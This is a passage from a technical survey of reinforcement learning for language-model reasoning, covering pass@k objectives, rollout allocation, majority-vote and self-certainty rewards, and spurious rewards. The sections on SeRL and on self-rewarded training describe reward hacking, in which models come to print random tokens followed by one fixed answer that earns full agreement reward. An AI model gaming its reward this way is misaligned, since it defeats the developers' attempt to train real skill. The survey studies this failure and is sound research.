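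The puzzles are where a new skill is most likely to appear, because the starting model must have failed most of them. But a gain in pass@1 doesn't show that the starting model would also have failed in 256 attempts. Longer training alone is also not enough, since pass@256 fell steadily in Yue and colleagues' own run. The mix of tasks and the methods used to keep outputs varied may matter more.

Whether a skill counts as new also depends on the number of attempts. A model that finds a solution once in 100,000 samples has only a 1% chance of finding it in 1,024, so the test would usually record the skill as absent. If training then made the solution common, the training would seem to have created the skill.

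Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found that some questions gained a correct solution after training, but more lost one, at the numbers of samples they tested.

Two papers from 2026 are relevant to the dispute. Cai and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Ordinary GRPO lowered the average by 0.5 points, while their curriculum raised it by 9.8. In each of the curriculum's three rounds, they drew 256 samples per training question to find questions at the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO.

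The teacher's solutions supply outside reasoning, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds ability by itself. Yue and colleagues had already found that training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raises pass@k at every k. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A Qwen3 model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on the first attempt, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish or format answers.

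The average change under ordinary GRPO is small, but some individual changes are large. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also report mixed results at k = 1,024 in *Where to Spend Rollouts*. On AIME 2025, GRPO raised the result for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 56.7% to 63.3% and lowered it for a 1.5-billion-parameter one from 63.3% to 56.7%. Each of those changes amounts to two questions out of 30.

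On this evidence, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a small model produce its existing solutions more reliably and often makes it lose some rare ones, but there are too many exceptions to treat this as a law. None of these models has more than 32 billion parameters. Frontier laboratories train much larger models on tasks and for lengths of time they don't disclose, and these curves don't show the effects of that training.

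### Aiming at pass@k

If a user will draw k samples and needs only one to be right, training can optimize pass@k directly. The Codex paper's estimator averages over every set of k samples from the group. In the running example, 10 of the 28 pairs contain two wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1 − 10/28 = 0.643.

For a question with success probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Differentiating gives

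$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = \nabla\big[1 - (1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

Training for pass@k multiplies each question's ordinary gradient, ∇p, by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's chance of solving the question in one attempt. For k = 8, this weight is 0.30 at p = 0.375 and 5.6 at p = 0.05. Questions that the model solves less than about 26% of the time count for more than in ordinary training, and easier ones count for less.

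The weight alone overstates the effect on hard questions, because ∇p is small for them. The gradient ∇p equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average gradients of correct and wrong samples, so the full multiplier on that difference is kp(1 − p)^k, which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1).

| Success probability p | Weight on ∇p for pass@8 | Full multiplier, pass@1 | Full multiplier, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
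| 0.01 | 7.5 | 0.010 | 0.074 |
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 0.048 | 0.27 |
| 0.11 | 3.5 | 0.099 | 0.35 |
| 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.234 | 0.070 |

Training for pass@8 concentrates on questions that the model solves about one time in nine. If every sample in a group fails, that group provides no training signal, however large its weight.

### Which sample gets the credit

A set's reward has to be divided among its samples. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, developed several ways to do this at Google. One of them draws N samples and imitates a correct one if there is any, ignoring the wrong ones. With f = 1 − p as the chance that a sample fails, the weight on the imitated sample is

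$$\frac{N f^{N-1}(1-f)}{1 - f^N}$$

For N = 8, this value is 0.11 when p = 0.375 and 0.83 when p = 0.05. Groups without a correct sample contribute nothing to the update, which on average equals the gradient of pass@N.

Some rewards aren't just 0 or 1, such as the fraction of tests a program passes. The natural measure for these is max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples. It equals pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1. With the reward-model scores in the running example, max@2 is 0.70.

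*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025), from JetBrains Research, compares several rules for max@k. The simplest gives credit only to the best sample in the group, equal to its reward minus either the average reward or the second-best reward. Subtracting the second-best reward gives the amount by which the group's maximum reward would fall without the best sample. The main text attributes this version to *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and colleagues, 2025), but an appendix attributes it to Chow and colleagues. Tang and colleagues also derived an objective for majority voting.

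*Pass@k Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) applies the same idea to every set of k samples within a larger group. A sample's credit in each set is the set's highest reward minus what the highest would be without that sample. Averaging this credit over all the sets gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of max@k. The table shows how each rule would treat four of the eight samples, scored by the reward model.

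| Rule | Sample 1 (score 0.9) | Sample 5 (0.8) | Sample 3 (0.5) | Sample 8 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, minus the group average | +0.363 | +0.263 | −0.038 | −0.438 |
| Best only, minus the average | +0.363 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best only, minus the second best | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs, minus the highest without the sample | +0.104 | +0.079 | +0.025 | 0 |

Rewarding only the best sample gives all the credit to sample 1, whose answer is wrong, while using all pairs still gives some credit to sample 5, whose answer is correct.

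With the verifier's rewards, a correct sample earns credit only in sets where every other sample is wrong. If c of n samples are correct, its credit is

$$\binom{n-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

In the running example, this is 5/28 = 0.18 for k = 2 and zero for k = 7 or 8, because any seven of the eight samples include at least two correct ones. Groups therefore need to be much larger than k, or most will provide little information about pass@k.

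These rules assume that the samples come from the current policy. When the same samples are used for several updates, the probability of a set is multiplied by the product of its samples' probability ratios. Including that product for every set would take too much computation, so Bagirov and colleagues approximate it by assuming that each ratio stays close to 1.

### What these methods gained

Chow and colleagues tested their methods on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. On the MATH benchmark, rewarding the best of 32 samples raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. On the HumanEval programming problems, the method that imitates only correct samples raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

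Bagirov and colleagues got less encouraging results. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 2,490 programming problems from CodeContests, with eight samples per problem and three updates from each batch. The reward was the share of tests passed.

| Training | CodeContests, max@1 | CodeContests, max@128 | LiveCodeBench, max@1 | LiveCodeBench, max@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
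| Ordinary GRPO, one pass through the data | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary GRPO, four passes | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |
| Best only, minus the average | 0.375 | 0.702 | 0.309 | 0.593 |
| Best only, minus the second best | 0.394 | 0.678 | 0.315 | 0.557 |
| All sets (Walder and Karkhanis) | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.333 | 0.530 |
| All sets, corrected for old samples | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

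Every method improved performance on a single attempt. But at k = 128, which these objectives should favour, all except the corrected version did worse than the model before training. The rules designed for fresh samples may have done worse because of the repeated updates and because Bagirov and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each method. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, raised the all-sets rule's score to 0.693 on CodeContests.

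The paper's headline gain of 3.7 points was measured on another programming benchmark, against the best of these rival rules. Against ordinary GRPO with one pass through the data, the corrected method gained only 1.7 points at k = 128 on CodeContests and 0.8 on LiveCodeBench. Four passes of ordinary GRPO beat the corrected method on LiveCodeBench at both values of k. Longer training improved max@128 there about as much as the new objective did.

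The kind of reward mattered more than the rule for dividing it. In another experiment, ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 on CodeContests from 0.211 to 0.257 when the reward was the share of tests passed, but lowered it to 0.092 when only programs that passed every test earned a reward.

### A correct answer nobody can pick out

A high pass@k helps a user only if something can pick out a correct sample. In the running example, both the vote and the reward model pick 42, which is wrong.

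Experiments by Chow and colleagues show how large the gap can be between generating a correct answer and selecting it. Before training, their Gemma model had a pass@32 of 60.0% on MATH, but accuracy was only 26.8% when a learned scorer chose among the 32 samples, compared with about 22% for a single sample. Raising pass@32 to 67% does not fix the scorer's poor selection, which is the main problem for a user who relies on it.

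Chow and colleagues therefore also trained with the scorer in the loop, rewarding the model when the sample the scorer picks is correct. If the pick is correct, the update lowers the probability of outputs that the scorer would have ranked above it, and if the pick is wrong, the update raises their probability. The model learns to avoid answers that mislead its scorer. The accuracy of the scorer's pick from 32 samples rose to 30.8%, and single-sample accuracy rose from 22% to 26%, but pass@32 hardly changed. Training on the true reward alone improved the scorer's picks by much less. Improving the scorer's picks and improving pass@k call for different training, and the method that suits a scorer needs that same scorer at test time.

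The objection is weaker for proofs that software can check and code with good tests, because the correct sample is easy to identify. It also matters less during training, when the developer has the answers. Wang and colleagues point out that a question with no correct samples gives no learning signal, so pass@k indicates which questions the model can still learn from. This is a reason to preserve pass@k for k roughly equal to the group size used in training, which is usually well below 1,024.

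### Spending samples on questions the model might solve

Developers can also try to protect pass@k without changing the reward, by drawing more samples for some questions than for others. Wang and colleagues' version, HORA ("hit-utility optimal rollout allocation"), draws eight samples for every question in a batch, then divides the remaining samples among the questions according to the results.

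HORA initially treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If c of eight samples are correct, it estimates the chance that the next one is correct as (c + 1)/10. It values each additional sample by the chance that it will be the first correct one among the new samples, so this value falls as a question receives more new samples.

| Correct in the first eight | Value of the 1st extra sample | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
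|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.068 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.218 | 0.127 | 0.078 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.003 |

The software gives each new sample to the question where it has the highest value. A question like the one in the running example gets three extra samples before a question with no successes gets its first. After that, the question with no successes gets most of the samples, because the value of each additional sample falls slowly for that question.

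During training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 15% of questions had no correct answer among their first eight samples. These questions received 58% of the remaining sampling budget. On average, each got 104 extra samples and ended with 3.6 correct ones. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a group of 32 samples has a 27% chance of containing a correct one, and a group of 112 has a 68% chance.

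HORA and GRPO used the same total number of samples, an average of 32 per question. Compared with GRPO, HORA raised this model's pass@1 on MATH-500 from 70.8% to 73.9% and its pass@1024 on AIME 2025 from 66.7% to 73.3%. The untrained model's pass@1024 on AIME 2025 was 70.0%. Across three model sizes and four benchmarks, HORA improved pass@k at the largest k in 10 of 12 comparisons, and pass@1 stayed about the same for the smaller models. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model still had the highest pass@k on three of the four benchmarks.

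Wang and colleagues also compared rules for allocating the sampling budget on a 3-billion-parameter model, again by pass@1024 on AIME 2025. HORA reached 70.0%, equal groups 63.3%, and VIP, a 2026 method designed to make the updates less noisy, 60.0%. DARS, a 2025 method that adds samples for hard questions, reached 50.0%, though it may not have used its full budget. Giving all the extra samples to questions with no successes reached only 56.7% and lowered pass@1 on all four benchmarks, so favouring the hardest questions isn't enough. HORA also needs enough samples left to reallocate after the initial eight per question. With an average of 16 samples per question, the initial eight used half the budget, and HORA and GRPO tied at 60.0%.

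## Agreement between samples as a reward, 2022 to 2026

Training for the best of k attempts requires gold labels, or at least a scorer that developers trust. Developers who have neither can reward the answers on which the model's samples agree.

### From voting to training on the vote

Agreement between samples was first used to choose an answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled several chains of reasoning for a question and returned the most common final answer, a method called self-consistency. It helps when correct chains reach the same answer and mistakes lead to different wrong answers.

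*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) measured the effect of voting on Google's Minerva models. The 62-billion-parameter version solved 26.5% of the MATH benchmark with greedy decoding and 42.0% with voting. Voting also beat choosing the sample with the highest log-likelihood. With 256 samples per question, the most common answer was right on 43.4% of questions, and the right answer was among the five most common on 64.9%. On about a fifth of questions, then, the right answer ranked between second and fifth, as in the running example, where it comes second.

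In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on the samples of its own reasoning that led to the majority answer. This is rejection sampling with a majority vote in place of the verifier. The trained model's accuracy seems limited to that of the initial vote, since the model learns to give on its first attempt the answer the vote would have returned.

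### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without their gold labels. For each question, TTRL draws 64 samples, extracts the final answer from each and uses the most common answer as the label. A sample earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. To save computation, the GRPO update uses only 32 of the 64 samples. Later samples come from the updated policy, so the label for a question can change the next time the question comes up.

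The table shows average single-sample accuracy in percent, before and after training on each benchmark separately.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
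| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

With long reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B still rose from 72.5% to 82.5% on AIME 2024. The AIME gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems repeatable. The project's code repository, PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), lists three further runs that scored 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7% with greedy decoding, a difference of one question out of 30.

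TTRL trains on the test questions, so these scores can't be fairly compared with those of models that never saw the questions, as Zuo and colleagues acknowledge. Two other results are more informative. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its accuracy on the others, so the model was not just memorising answers. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning with the vote worked nearly as well as with the gold labels for the same questions.

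Some of the gain probably isn't mathematical skill. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of the medium ones, and its answers to the easiest averaged 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After TTRL, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems in an average of 624 tokens. The initial low score and long answers may mean that the model was failing to stop or to state its answer clearly, which training on a vote over extracted answers would correct quickly. The gain was 16.8 points on the hardest problems, compared with 45.4 on the easiest.

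### How a model can pass its own vote

The trained models exceeded the supposed ceiling. On AMC, the final single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was more than 20 points above its initial maj@16. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-sample accuracy exceeded its initial maj@64 on every benchmark tested, and voting among the trained model's samples raised accuracy further.

The extra accuracy must come mostly from transfer between questions. Reinforcing the most common answer makes it more common, so if the model learned each question separately, a wrong majority would normally stay wrong. But training on questions where the vote is right improves the model's reasoning in general, and on some other questions the correct answer then becomes more common than the wrong one. Because the software recomputes the labels, the new majority becomes the target. Fine-tuning once on a fixed set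 of votes would miss these corrections. The training curves fit this explanation, since maj@16 rose together with single-sample accuracy.

Zuo and colleagues also point to what they call a "lucky hit", in which the label is wrong but a sample gives a different wrong answer, so it gets a reward of 0, as it would with the gold label. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the right label for 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of its samples.

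The 92% reward accuracy overstates how useful the rewards are. With a single-sample accuracy of about 13%, a scorer that gave every sample a reward of 0 would be right about 87% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it. When the label is wrong, every sample that the update reinforces is also wrong. Wrong answers that differ from one another limit how many samples get a false reward, but they don't direct the model to the correct answer.

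### The vote on the eight answers

In the running example, the four samples that answer 42 get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so GRPO gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the rest −1. The three correct samples receive the same penalty as sample 8, which answers 12. Only sample 8 gets the reward that the verifier would have given it.

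If the most common answer in a group of samples is wrong, rewarding agreement will probably make that answer more common in the next group. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which the wrong answer's share of the vote grows from round to round. It proposes checking answers with an external tool before trusting the vote, which brings back a kind of verifier.

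Would a larger vote help? Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. The sampled majority may differ from the policy's most likely answer by chance, or the most likely answer may itself be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, where a sample is correct with probability ρ, the chance of the first error with m samples is at most

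$$\exp\!\big(-2m\,(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2})^2\big)$$

More samples reduce this error but don't affect the second. If the policy's true probabilities match the shares in the running example, a vote among eight new samples returns the correct answer, 36, about 34% of the time, and a vote among 64 returns it about 14% of the time.

Wang and colleagues update the model more cautiously when the majority is small, and report matching or beating the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts the majority as correct only when it meets a strict threshold, and labels some answers as wrong so that the model can learn from ruling them out. These precautions address weak majorities, but the more serious errors come from large majorities that are wrong, which Wang and colleagues' method can't detect.

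### Other ways to reward agreement

*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 1-or-0 reward but has the model write most of its own training questions. The model writes new problems starting from 500 mathematics problems, and the software removes near-duplicates, questions of unsuitable length, and questions where the majority answer's share is too high or too low. The model learns little from questions it answers almost unanimously, and a very small majority suggests that the question is too hard or makes no sense. Without the filter on the majority's share, training led to reward hacking.

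SeRL raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 47.6% to 52.6% in three rounds. Reinforcement learning on 7,500 problems with gold labels reached 49.7% in one round, compared with 48.6% for SeRL after one round. The vote also did much better than letting the model grade its own answers. The self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues, with a grading prompt adapted to mathematics, lowered the same model's score to 32.7% in three rounds.

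EMPO (entropy minimised policy optimisation), which Zhang, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Right Question Is Already Half the Answer* (2025), groups samples by meaning. Each sample's reward is the share of the group that falls in its cluster:

$$r_i = \frac{|\text{cluster containing } y_i|}{G}$$

Raising this reward lowers the group's semantic entropy. Clustering counts answers with the same meaning together even when their wording differs, and the graded reward is higher for an answer nearly as common as the top one than for a rare one. In the running example, the advantages under GRPO would be +0.77 for 42, −0.26 for 36 and −2.32 for 12. The correct answer, 36, is still penalized, but much less than under the vote.

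Another group of methods tries to make agreement harder to reach by mistake. Co-Reward, a 2025 method that later work calls Co-rewarding, has the model answer both the original question x and a rephrased version x′. The majority answer to one version becomes the label for the other:

$$r(y_i \mid x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \text{answer}(y_i) = \text{majority}(x'), \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

If the wording of the original question misled the model into answering 42, the majority answer to the rephrased version may be 36, which is correct, and training would then reinforce the correct samples. If the model made a mathematical mistake, the majority answer will probably be 42 for both versions.

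*TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead pools samples from several phrasings of a question and takes one joint vote, alternating this with separate votes for each phrasing. It raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from TTRL's 41.3% to 47.5% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 46.0% to 48.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. However, the prompt for writing the new phrasings includes the majority answer to the original question. A wrong answer could influence the new phrasings, so their votes are not fully independent checks.

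Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, published in January, base the reward on the whole distribution of answers. Their method, DARE, counts how many samples n(a) give each answer a and divides by u(a), the average uncertainty of the next-token probabilities in those samples:

$$\hat p(a) = \frac{n(a)/u(a)}{\sum_{b} n(b)/u(b)}$$

A small constant prevents division by zero. The software first removes answers with a very low p̂. Each remaining sample's reward is p̂ for its answer plus a bonus, α(1 − n/G)(1 − u), which favours rare answers that the model wrote with little uncertainty.

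The table compares the rewards in the running example. The Co-Reward values are for a case where the majority answer to the rephrased question is 36. The DARE values leave out the bonus and the removal step, and use assumed uncertainties of 0.4 for 42, 0.2 for 36 and 0.8 for 12.

| Method | Reward for 42 | Reward for 36 | Reward for 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL and SeRL | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| EMPO | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
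| Co-Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DARE | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

DARE favours 36 here only because of the assumed uncertainties. If all the answers were equally uncertain, p̂ would equal each answer's share of the samples. 42 would then still get the highest reward, because the bonus can narrow the gap but not reverse it.

DARE outperformed TTRL on all five benchmarks with both models that Du and colleagues tested. The average gain was 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 2.0 for Qwen3-1.7B. The paper's headline improvement of 25.3% on AIME 2024 is a relative gain, from 15.8% to 19.8%, which is equivalent to slightly more than one extra correct answer on the 30-question exam.

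### Certainty within one output

The model's token probabilities also offer a reward that involves no comparison of answers. RENT, from Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), rewards low entropy in the next-token distribution, averaged over the output:

$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Intuitor, from Zhao and colleagues (2025), uses a measure called self-certainty, which is the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution U over the vocabulary to the model's next-token distribution:

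$$r(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Both rewards rise when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. In a three-token vocabulary with probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, halving the temperature lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.79 nats and raises self-certainty from 0.15 to 0.50. Self-certainty changes more because it weights every token equally, so it rises sharply when unlikely tokens become even less likely. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses a related measure, the average negative log-probability of only the k most likely tokens. If k equalled the vocabulary size, this measure would differ from self-certainty only by a constant.

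A certainty reward needs only one output and no extracted answer, though GRPO still needs a group of outputs for its baseline. But it measures how confident the model was at each token, and a model can be confident throughout a wrong solution. Voting at least tests whether different lines of reasoning reach the same answer. In the running example, a certainty reward could favour sample 5 over sample 1, or the reverse, regardless of how many samples reached 36 or 42.

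In a comparison by Du and colleagues, TTRL scored higher than Intuitor on all five benchmarks with both models. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, TTRL scored 73.0% and Intuitor 70.0%. Co-rewarding usually scored between them. The ranking needs independent confirmation because Du and colleagues ran these methods as baselines for their own, but it agrees with the older finding on Minerva that voting selects answers better than log-likelihood.

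Both kinds of reward come from the model itself, and training on either can collapse after early success, as *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes.

### Where voting works and what it costs

Voting requires answers that software can match, such as numbers, short expressions or multiple-choice letters, and the software must recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same answer. When there are few possible answers, as on a question with four options, wrong samples often agree by chance, so "lucky hits" are rarer. This may be one reason TTRL gained so little on GPQA Diamond, though weaker knowledge of science may be another.

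Eight sampled essays or long explanations would normally all be different, so each would get one vote. Clustering by meaning helps with short factual answers in free text, but good essays can make different arguments, and rewarding similarity would push the model towards the most conventional one. Programs are an intermediate case, since software can run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

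Voting removes the need for labels but requires many samples. On AIME 2024, TTRL used 80 episodes. If each episode is one pass through the questions, that makes 5,120 samples per question, or about 154,000 for 30 questions, each up to 3,072 tokens long in the main experiments. A single vote with 64 samples per question would take 1,920 samples in total. *ETTRL*, a variant that lets samples share their opening text and branch where the model is uncertain, reports better results with Llama-3.1-8B on 60% of the token budget. For a small set of questions that need answering only once, voting without training still takes far less computation. Training makes more sense when the model will later answer many similar questions with one sample each.

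## Why agreement rewards work and then fail, 2025 to 2026

Zuo and colleagues trained TTRL on benchmarks with at most a few hundred questions. With thousands of questions and longer training, accuracy under the same reward tends to rise at first and then collapse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, followed a model through both phases.

### From improvement to collapse

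Their method, self-rewarded training (SRT), also gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO, drawing 32 samples for each of 16 questions per step, and tested it on competition questions from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. They ran SRT on two training sets, 12,000 MATH problems and 919 older AIME problems. With each, peak test accuracy was about double the starting accuracy and roughly equal to the peak from training with gold labels.

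On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, SRT kept pace with gold-label training only for a while. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the accuracy that gold labels eventually gave. Its accuracy then got much worse, while gold-label training kept improving the model. The MATH run also collapsed when training went beyond two passes through the data.

When the model collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The model now wrote a string of essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This is a pure case of reward hacking, because the reward depends only on agreement, and a policy that answered 7 to every question would earn the maximum. The reward also can't correct the collapse, because when all the answers in a group match, they earn the same reward and the group provides no training signal.

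When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off and stayed high. The samples for each question soon agreed, so they stopped providing a training signal before the model had learned to give every question the same answer. A large training set keeps supplying new questions on which the samples disagree, and training on each one rewards any change that makes answers more uniform.

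### Rewards that carry no information

The early improvement also needs explaining, because Qwen models can improve under rewards unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500.

| Reward given for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the gold label | 29.1 |
| Matching the majority answer | 27.1 |
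| Matching an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Correct format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points, most of the 27.1 points gained with the vote. On these figures, the information in the vote added at most about six points, and the information in the gold labels about eight.

The starting score is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised results. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a review of the paper, reports that its baseline of 49.4% may be about 15 points too low, as the figure elsewhere is 64.3%. If the higher figure is right, random rewards raised the score by only about 6.5 points and gold labels by about 14. The same research team found in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt, without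 any training, raised the score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Much of the apparent learning may therefore consist of getting the model to use skills it already had.

Random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction, even though they are independent of the sampled output and their updates should average to zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping, which can strengthen behaviours learned in pretraining, such as Qwen2.5-Math's reasoning in code. Other researchers suspect contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the training data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained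 the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that spurious rewards switch the model towards retrieving memorised answers.

Neither explanation accounts for all the results. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that finds the clipping bias too small to provide a training signal and reports gains on models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems described as uncontaminated, and found that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the training questions were strings of random tokens and the rewards were decided by coin toss. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, the score of a version of OLMo-2 on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as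 68.5%. The model can't have learned this from the questions or the rewards, so the instruction must have drawn out existing behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards had little benefit for Llama and OLMo-2, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped its Llama model on only two logic tasks. The effect therefore depends on the model, the task and the prompt. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several model families. For agreement rewards, a run with random rewards is the obvious control, since a gain over the untrained model doesn't by itself show that the model learned from the votes.

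### What repeated voting does to one question

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* explains both the rise and the fall by sharpening, which means moving probability towards outputs the model already favoured. Take a single question and let p be the probability of the majority answer. As in the derivation of DPO, the policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Since the vote's reward r is 1 or 0, the factor is exp(1/β) for the majority answer and 1 for everything else, so the new probability is

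$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ removes the denominator:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β), whether or not it is correct. The table shows the effect on the running example with β = 1.

| Rounds | 42 | 36 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
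| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The correct answer, 36, remains three times as likely as 12, but both probabilities approach zero. In the limit, the policy produces only outputs that end in 42, in the same relative proportions as before training. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already proved a similar result for majority voting.

The calculation makes the strong assumptions that each round reaches its optimum and that the KL penalty measures distance from the policy at the start of that round. Real training takes one small step per round, so exp(1/β) is the most the odds can grow in a round. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, the probability of 42 would stop at 0.73 for β = 1. A fixed reference gives little protection in practice, because developers use a very small β or none. Shafayat and colleagues used 0.001.

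If the majority answer to each question also stayed the same throughout training, accuracy on the training questions would end up equal to the accuracy of the initial vote, which is usually higher than that of a single sample. Sharpening each question separately can therefore explain a rise followed by a plateau, but not a fall below the starting accuracy, which requires correct majorities to turn into wrong ones. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, saw this happen in three Qwen3 models, where the accuracy of the vote's labels kept falling before test accuracy dropped sharply. When they left out the questions with wrong labels, training remained stable.

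### Sampling error and wrong majorities

The analysis of majority-vote labels by Wang and colleagues, which separates sampling error from wrong majorities, also gives the exact chance of a wrong label when a question has two possible answers and the number of samples is odd. Let B be 1 if the policy's more likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that the sampled majority differs from the more likely answer. The chance is

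$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V)$$

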